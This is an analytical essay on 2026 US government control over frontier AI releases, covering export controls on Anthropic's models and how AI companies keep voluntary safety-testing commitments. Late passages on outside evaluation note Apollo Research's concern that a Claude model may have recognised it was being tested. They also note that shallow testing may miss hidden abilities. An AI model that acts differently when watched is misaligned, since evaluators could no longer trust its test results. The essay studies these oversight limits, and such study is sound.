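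OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies the next day. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The law firm Steptoe noted in *The Weekly Inference* that the list of companies was secret and that others had no way to apply. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

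CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released the model publicly on July 9. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

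*Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said it received a green light. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not list the changes. He called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

The two cases differ legally. Anthropic faced a licence requirement with penalties, so the government was using a legal power, whether or not it was entitled to. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait but did so for thirteen days after its limited launch, which is de facto licensing.

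It is harder to establish that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had begun discussing the release with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it would probably have cooperated to some extent anyway. But the approval of individual customers went further than OpenAI expected. Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily before the government used export controls, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might follow a refusal.

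In mid-July CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the latest frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

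### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in remarks reported by S&P Global that other departments review ordinary export licence applications but do not have to sign off on these letters.

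The dispute is over whether a person who only uses a model receives an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, works through the rules. Suppose a Canadian programmer sends Fable a prompt and gets an answer. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so if the programmer is in Canada, only the answer crosses the border. If the programmer is in the United States, nothing crosses it, and Commerce has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

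The case then depends on what counts as a "release". The bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model.

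Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of such copying. The essay compares this to ordinary software. With much effort, engineers can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. If that possibility does not make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answer one. Distillation is also a different danger from the one officials described in June, that someone might use Fable to attack computer systems.

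Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who criticised the fate of the May draft order, suggests a theory that fits this danger better. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights, though a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers. He calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software. The House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access, presumably because its supporters doubted that existing law went that far.

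Another difficulty is that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but its letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the public record gave the department a factual basis for finding a risk, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent". A letter limited to the listed countries would have been easier to defend, though Anthropic might still have had to shut the models down because it could not check nationality.

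Other laws fit no better. The Treasury's sanctions powers have covered some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from them, and a model's answers may qualify. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have added a category for model weights.

### What a court could review

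Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds legal software on Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, who lost the tools they needed for their jobs. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and planned to seek an order suspending it in the meantime. The company mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes.

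A judge could have decided whether access is an export, because that depends on the meaning of a statute and its regulations, but would have been much less likely to question the department's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was. *Out of Control*, an article on a different export rule in the Chicago Journal of International Law, lists the claims that affected businesses can bring: that officials exceeded their statutory authority, that certain enforcement actions broke administrative law, or that Congress gave away too much of its power. It calls these "relative long shots" because courts are so deferential on national security. Moloney (2025) similarly finds that Commerce's decisions to put foreign companies on its export blacklist get "limited judicial review".

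Courts do not always defer to the government. A federal judge had already ruled that the Defense Department acted unconstitutionally when it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). No court ruled on the export dispute, because Legion dropped its case once Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. One of the lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

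The government could therefore issue a similar letter tomorrow, and the legal question would still be open. A restriction that lasts two or three weeks can do serious damage and end before a court rules. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge in court, since it had agreed to a request and received no order that a judge could set aside.

### Dean Ball's objection that nobody knows the requirements

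On June 26, the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, the Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that the June order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The post appears to be by Dean Ball, who works at the foundation. That week's issue of thezvi's newsletter, *The Once And Future Fable #5*, lists "What Is To Be Done. Dean Ball offers his thoughts" in its contents. If Ball wrote the post, he had himself proposed voluntary federal testing a month earlier.

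The post's main complaint is that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer can read the standard and decide how to meet it. In June, a developer with a model as capable as Mythos could only ask officials what would satisfy them.

The objection was fair at the time. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before launching it and still had to withdraw it three days later. The objection has weakened a little since August, when officials discussed their finished framework with companies. But in October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

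### The Center for American Progress on rules from Congress

Adam Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In his August article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. The government influences what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it.

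Conner worries that this administration can use its power over dangerous models secretly and has a record of punishing its opponents. He does not object to the government having some such power, and he accepts that the June action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. But he imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. They could also hold up one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Neither is known to have happened, but the secrecy would make both hard to discover.

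He wants Congress to hold hearings and write clear requirements for frontier models. The law might let the president restrict a model temporarily. Whatever legal authority the president used, the restriction would be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

These safeguards would have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI. Commerce would have had to disclose its reasons for the letter, and a court could have reviewed them. But officials could still avoid court review by simply asking a developer to wait. Congress could close that gap by requiring officials to put any such request in writing and publish it after a short delay.

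### Just Security on how discretion helps the leading companies

Most versions of the objection treat the companies as victims, but Just Security's essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written before the June 12 controls, says they could benefit. A "Chokepoint State" is a government that rules by controlling access to something everyone needs, and so can reward allies and punish enemies. The June order could let the White House and a few developers restrict the best models to "trusted partners" for as long as they liked.

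On this view, leading companies have good reasons to volunteer, because doing so lets them help write the rules, gain the government's endorsement and make it harder for competitors to catch up. As long as they are confident of their influence, a process that depends on officials' discretion "may suit insiders just fine". The essay predicts that making the process compulsory would only entrench these companies further, which puts it at odds with Conner's proposal.

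The next few weeks provided some evidence on both sides. Discretion hurt Anthropic, which lost its two newest products for more than two weeks, and OpenAI complained publicly about a process it had joined. The restrictions also ended fairly quickly. But when Anthropic's models came back, the company was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks, and had offered to supply the government with evaluations and tools. Smaller developers could join later, but the largest companies were writing the first draft. The essay therefore seems wrong about how safe insiders are, but more convincing about who shapes the rules.

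### The administration's defence

Critics often treat the June order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing as a promise that officials broke when they imposed export controls ten days later. The administration can reply that the disclaimer never limited its powers under export law. This reply addresses the charge that the controls violated the order, but not the complaint that companies could no longer rely on the word "voluntary".

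Officials also gave a security reason. David Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Kessler said his bureau had relied on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a telephone call. When pressed on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer could worry developers considering a voluntary test, because it suggests that CAISI's findings can support a compulsory order from another part of the same department.

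Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was, and its comparison with weaker models is strong evidence for its view if the tests were sound. It also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But CAISI has published nothing about the jailbreak or the safeguards, and the government has not released the evidence that persuaded it to act, so outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

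The best argument for the restrictions is that they were temporary. Officials can restore a hosted model they wrongly switched off, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital or a bank. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down only until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly a few weeks. Export controls were also available immediately, while a new statute would have taken months. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials are left with "blunt tools" because they lack a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies.

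This is a better argument for a short emergency power than for what the government did. The letter gave no detailed reasons, and it covered allied governments' testers as well as potential attackers. The ban also hurt customers like Legion, which told the court that the harm was "existential". Officials could have given Anthropic a written explanation of the danger and set a date for reviewing the ban without acting more slowly.

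### Agreement between supporters and opponents of mandatory rules

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the June directive because it amounts to mandatory preclearance, which the institute opposes, and brings the delay and uncertainty of licensing. Transformer, an AI policy publication, thinks a licensing regime might be necessary but calls this "the worst version of one", because officials acted after the release without a formal test or an agreed threshold. In its view, the government imposed that delay and uncertainty without the reliable testing that might have made licensing worthwhile.

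Both sides also have reason to fear favouritism. Companies that oppose regulation do not want their products to depend on their relations with the president, while safety advocates worry that a dangerous model could be released because its developer has better relations with him. By late June some people in the industry were longing for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

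They can therefore agree on many procedures, such as published criteria and appeals to a court. The libertarian Cato Institute and the more liberal Brennan Center both want Congress to act. But the Brennan Center suggests an independent authority that might license advanced models, while R Street would object to that authority even if its rules were public and its decisions fair.

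## Why the same arrangement is read in opposite ways

When President Trump signed the June 2026 order, analysts disagreed about which side had won. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw a victory for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* said the administration had "little appetite to regulate the booming AI industry". Dean Ball thought the officials most worried about safety had won and David Sacks had lost.

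Part of the disagreement is about what the order will lead to. Two people who read its text the same way will still view it differently if one expects it to result in a compulsory testing law and the other expects it to prevent one.

### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an observer values a voluntary testing scheme at

b + (p1 − p0) × L

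Here b is the immediate benefit of the scheme, such as testers finding flaws before a release. The probability of a binding law is p1 if the scheme exists and p0 if it does not. L is the value of that law to the observer, which is negative if the observer thinks the law would do harm.

Suppose b = 1, p0 = 0.4, and an advocate of the law has L = 10. If the advocate expects the scheme to make a law more likely, with p1 = 0.6, the scheme is worth 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. If the advocate expects Congress to lose interest once a scheme is in place, with p1 = 0.2, the scheme is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. For an opponent of the law, with L = −10, the two results swap.

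| | Scheme makes a law more likely (p1 = 0.6) | Scheme makes a law less likely (p1 = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the law (L = 10) | +3 | −1 |
| Opposes the law (L = −10) | −1 | +3 |

Real people and groups fit each of the four cells, at least roughly.

- Wants a law and sees a foundation (+3): Americans for Responsible Innovation called the order it was expecting in May a "necessary first step" and asked the president to work with Congress to put the regime into statute.
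- Wants a law and sees a substitute (−1): Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made this argument about the Senate's AI forums rather than about testing, calling them a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum from regulation.
- Opposes a law and expects the scheme to forestall it (+3): Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing in May 2026 partly because they thought it the likeliest way to keep a mandatory framework "off the table".
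- Opposes a law and expects the scheme to harden into one (−1): the trade association NetChoice feared that the June order's framework would not stay voluntary, and Ball by then thought the order was laying the groundwork for licensing.

Ball appears twice because he was judging two different schemes. He had proposed public tests run by CAISI, while the order set up a classified benchmark under the NSA. His colleague Samuel Hammond also disliked the secrecy but welcomed the order, because he was less worried that it would turn into licensing. Ball and Hammond seem to differ mainly about p1.

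People with opposite aims can therefore support the same scheme because they expect it to have opposite effects. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed government testing within six days of Ball and Frazier doing so. If one side expects the scheme to bring a law closer and the other expects it to keep a law away, they cannot both be right. Such an alliance is fragile because evidence that encourages one side should worry the other. If everyone came to believe p1 was 0.6, the law's opponents would value the scheme at −1 and should drop it.

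The advocate and the opponent can both support the scheme without making opposite predictions, though. With these numbers, the advocate supports it if p1 is above 0.3, and the opponent supports it if p1 is below 0.5. Between those values, both can support it for its present benefit. If b were 3 instead of 1, the scheme would be worth having in all four cells. So predictions about a future law matter most to people who think the tests achieve little.

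The model also leaves out ways a scheme can become binding without a law. By July 2026, the government had approved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models before their wide release, which Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) said would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Those who feared that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory were right that officials would gain control over releases, but officials gained it through export controls and a request to OpenAI, without a new law.

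### Disagreement about the benefit now

Some critics would set b below zero because tests can give false reassurance. In *Taking control*, a paper from the campaign group ControlAI, Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected that company safety frameworks reverse the usual burden of proof. Companies in other high-risk industries must show that their plans are safe, whereas the frameworks let an AI company continue until a test shows that its model is dangerous. A test that misses a danger therefore becomes a reason to continue. They thought the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit would fall short if governments endorsed such voluntary measures.

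With b = −1, an advocate who expects the scheme to lead to a law would still value it at +1, while one who expects it to hinder a law would value it at −3 and have a much stronger reason to oppose it.

Miotti and Wasil's objection applies less to a government benchmark, because the developer no longer evaluates its own model. Government testing can still mislead buyers in another way. Tillipman (2026) explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that being named a covered frontier model is "closer to a classified risk label" than a seal of approval. But most agencies cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they may treat participation in the process as a credential. Participation could then help a developer win customers even if the process had found its model dangerous.

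Whether early access is a benefit also depends on who is asked. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for American intelligence agencies not to have it. Görgen (2026), a government adviser in Brazil, quotes him in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* but sees the matter differently. In Görgen's view, a model that the NSA has tested in secret has become part of one country's intelligence apparatus before anyone else has seen it, and the testing does not amount to a safety review. An American official could reasonably give b a high value while a user in São Paulo put it near zero.

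Even supporters such as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede that a company that takes part will ship later than one that doesn't. They also cite Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, a 90-day review of every model would have testers reviewing about six models at a time, and a 30-day review about two. The shorter window in the signed order reduced the delay and the number of models under review at once, but it also gave testers less time to find problems. It could therefore have raised or lowered b.

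### Different comparisons

The formula compares a voluntary scheme with no scheme, but many critics compare the scheme with a statute. For the advocate with L = 10 who expects p1 to be 0.6, having no scheme is worth 4, because it leaves a 0.4 chance of a law worth 10. A statute passed today would be worth 10. The scheme is worth 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7, which is 3 more than having no scheme and 3 less than the statute.

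Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is therefore consistent in welcoming the June order while asking for a mandatory review. According to California Insider, Senator Bernie Sanders similarly called it "good news" that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat", and bad news that the order was voluntary.

Opponents of licensing can make the same comparison and sound far more pleased. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), praises the order as "a meaningful improvement over proposals that would turn frontier AI into a licensed industry". In the model, an opponent who expects p1 to be 0.2 values the scheme at 1 − 2 = −1 in total and a certain law at −10. For this opponent, the scheme is 9 better than the law but only 3 better than having no scheme, so much of the praise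 is relief at avoiding the law.

Frazier and Rozenshtein made a third comparison, between the May draft and what would follow if it were cancelled. They argued that the government would still be involved in AI, because officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. Ball had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also expected that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under pressure would improvise something "indiscriminate and panicked".

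This gives opponents of regulation a reason to accept a scheme even if it makes a law more likely. Suppose an opponent values no law at 0, a carefully written law at −10 and a panicked one at −20. The opponent thinks that without the scheme there is a 0.4 chance of a law, and that any such law would be panicked, so the expected value is 0.4 × −20 = −8. If the scheme ensured that any law was carefully written, the opponent should prefer it unless it raised the chance of a law above 0.8.

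The weak point is the assumption that a voluntary scheme leads to calmer decisions later. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department improvised with its letter to Anthropic. This is some evidence against the assumption, but not a fair test of it, because officials did not finish the framework until August.

### Trust in the officials in charge

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a dangerous model, but he distrusts the current president. He finds it easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding "unconstitutional content directives" as a condition of release, and sees "little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt". The Cato Institute (2026) wrote that the June order "supposedly" set up a voluntary process, and warned that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish "politically disfavored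 companies".

The two think tanks disagree about how much the government should regulate, but both think the value of a testing scheme depends on who runs it. A supporter of the administration could accept all their arguments about the risk of abuse and still value the scheme highly, because they trust current officials not to abuse it.

Trust also affects how people see an order's impermanence. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it a defect that the next administration could easily reverse the order. Someone who fears officials more than developers would see this as a safeguard, because a bad scheme created by order would be easier to end than one created by law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI clearly fears the developers more. In a statement that California Insider quoted, he said that "Big Tech will still try to cut corners on safety and security".

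### Public support for strategic reasons

Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would comply with the order. Sam Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". Tillipman asks why companies would embrace an order that cannot compel them, and gives several reasons they might do so without liking it.

One reason for companies to take part is that officials had not yet written the framework, and participants would help write it. Another is that agreeing to a voluntary regime is "the best argument against a mandatory one". Tillipman gives the most attention to government contracts. The main developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. They had also watched Anthropic's contract dispute lead to a "supply chain risk" designation and a government-wide order to stop using its technology,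 though a court temporarily blocked both. An agency could begin by giving bidders extra credit for taking part in the testing framework and later refuse bids from companies that don't.

In the model's terms, a company that values the scheme at −1 would still endorse it if publicly supporting it brought in business worth 2. Just Security says voluntary regulation also benefits leading companies outside the federal market by letting them "borrow the legitimacy of the state". Endorsing the scheme also commits companies to little, because taking part remains voluntary.

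OpenAI's response to the order shows how hard it is to infer a company's preference from its praise. The company published its blueprint for a compulsory test on the day Trump signed the order. If Altman thought the voluntary order had the balance right, it is odd that his company wanted Congress to change it. He may have meant that the order was right for the moment, or he may have seen nothing to gain from criticising the president. Anthropic also praised the order, although Dario Amodei thought it should have made testing mandatory.

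Opponents can be just as tactical. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks attended briefings on the May draft and indicated that he would not oppose it, then told Trump he feared it would act as de facto licensing. Such a warning is useful in a negotiation whether or not the speaker believes it. Sacks later secured the 30-day window and voluntary terms while others in the administration pushed to make testing mandatory, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But Sacks was probably sincere. Görgen recounts that Sacks had privately given a senior official the same warning, even after the drafters added the clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

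Safety advocates also have reasons to sound more pleased than they are. A group that wants the president to do more will usually thank him for what he has already done, and Aguirre's statement ends by encouraging Trump "to push further". Conduct is better evidence than any of these statements. A developer reveals more about its commitment to testing by submitting a model when a bad result could delay a profitable release than by praising the president.

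### The questions of fact

Some of the disagreement would survive any amount of evidence, because L partly reflects how much risk a person will accept in return for faster progress. The rest depends on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Do outside tests find dangers that developers would have missed, and do the developers then fix them? Outsiders cannot easily judge this for the June order while its framework remains unpublished.
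- How long do tests delay releases, and do customers mistake taking part for a good result?
- Do developers keep their promises to test when doing so becomes expensive?
- Do voluntary schemes make a binding law more likely than it would otherwise have been? *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that company frameworks informed rules in the European Union, California and New York, but those places might have passed laws anyway, with different content.
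- Does a binding law lead to better tests than developers already accept by agreement?
- Do officials apply the same standard to companies they like and companies they are fighting?

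## Do companies keep their voluntary testing commitments?

Leading AI companies mostly keep their promises to test new models and publish something about the results. They have been less reliable about promises that could make them delay a release or lose a lead over competitors, and several have since rewritten those promises. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, so it is a better guide to what they disclose than to what they do.

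### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for risks that included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept these promises.

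The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company whose next model was its best so far but still weaker than GPT-4 could have released it without testing. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and others joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is easy to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that twelve companies had published one and named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026.

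### What the compliance scores measure

Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13.

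The average is a poor measure of testing because the commitments also cover subjects such as watermarking and public education. Companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking, but many scored well only because they made no audio or image models. On testing, the researchers found public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk the commitments name, but no such evidence for the other fourteen companies.

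A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had promised public reports on their models but not proof that they had met the other commitments, so some may have met those privately. This is especially plausible for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help thieves. The scores also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done without the commitments.

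Stelling and colleagues scored what the twelve safety frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined the best provisions already in use would score 54 per cent, so most companies could promise far more by copying their competitors.

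The frameworks are weak on outside checks and on timing. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve a zero on whether the company promises not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. METR lists evaluation timelines among the elements that frameworks share, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve 10 per cent or less on whether they say how often the company would test.

These scores rate what companies promised, so a company that wrote a detailed framework and ignored it would outscore one that tested carefully but wrote little down. The criteria are also deliberately demanding for such a young industry. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the nonprofit that carried out the study, had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

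The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct because it also uses benchmark results, incident records and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. No company scored above a C+ overall. On risk assessment, the part closest to testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

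The institute could not verify what companies told it. Some of its indicators are unrelated to keeping commitments, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute campaigns for mandatory testing, and it chose both the indicators and the panel that did the grading. The grades are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for judging how many commitments each has kept.

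### Missing reports and weaker frameworks

xAI provides the clearest case of a broken promise. Its framework committed it to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cyber results exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published a month after the release, no longer contained those thresholds. There is no evidence that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but outsiders could no longer hold the company to them. xAI did not publish a model card for Grok 4 until the following month.

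Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 before publishing a safety report on the model. Google DeepMind's framework does not promise to publish evaluation results, so releasing a model without a report does not in itself violate the framework. But Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on safety evaluations.

xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their frameworks in 2025. In February, xAI said that outside red teams would test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's old threshold for automated research was a substantial acceleration of progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new one refers to "historical rates" without giving a figure. Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it would add little risk beyond what competitors'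 models already posed.

A company may have a good reason to change a threshold, such as finding that the old one measured the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but point out that unless the company explains the change, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or weakened its commitment. In its most controversial revision, in February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. It published its reasons at length.

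The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

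Failing to commit to act on test results is more serious than publishing a model card late. Without that commitment, a company can carry out every test it promised, find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. Companies that back away from such a commitment usually argue that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. In doing so, they concede that a voluntary pledge was unlikely to survive serious competition.

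### Releases that companies limited after testing

Companies have sometimes acted on bad test results. In the best-known case, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber capability and gave it several layers of safeguards. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos, it experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking skills.

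Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos shows that testing can change what a company releases, even without a law. It is weaker evidence that companies keep their commitments, because Anthropic's policy may not have required the company to hold the model back. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the tests on Opus 4.7 lists decisions under the policy as "not applicable" for cyber risk. If the same was true of Mythos, Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its policy.

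Developers usually also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. It based this on how fast its models' capabilities were improving and on the judgement of the executive in charge of its policy, who considered whether the model could replace senior researchers. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not use them for this decision. Outsiders cannot repeat the executive's judgement as they can a test, although an experienced manager may well be a better judge than a test that has become too easy for recent models.

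### How much access outside evaluators get

Early access for UK AISI was contentious in 2024, when several leading developers had yet to give the institute the unreleased models that the British government expected to test. The institute has since tested unreleased versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI also gave it prototype safeguards and unpublished details of how they work.

Four companies described their outside testing to the Future of Life Institute in 2026. The table combines their answers with what they published about each model.

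| | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Model without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Findings from before release need OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Two to three weeks | The company writes a summary and has the final say |
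| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased versions, including the model's reasoning | Not stated | Evaluators may publish after company review |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Model without safety training or filters | Not stated | Not stated |

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 does not mention any.

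Access of this kind is still fairly shallow by the standards of Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, or train it further on their own data.
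- With white-box access, they can examine and change the model's internal states.

A model without safety training still counts as black-box access, so every arrangement in the table belongs to the first level.

Evaluators also have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported two to three weeks, which is half to three-quarters of that time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025.

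Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. For example, a model might fail a test of whether it can break into a company's network only because the software connecting it to the network keeps crashing. An evaluator with five days may then report that the model lacks an ability it has, but with another two weeks could repair the software and repeat the test.

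Shallow access can lead to the same mistake. Nobody can try every prompt, so a black-box result depends heavily on how skilfully the evaluator chooses prompts. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and examining the model's internal states may reveal whether it is hiding something. For example, Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone when Apollo Research tested it, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests.

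Charnock and colleagues base these arguments on earlier research and do not measure how often short or shallow tests miss a dangerous ability. They acknowledge that longer access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release, and that deeper access raises the risk that secrets leak. The developer may also change the model while the evaluators are still testing it. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them.

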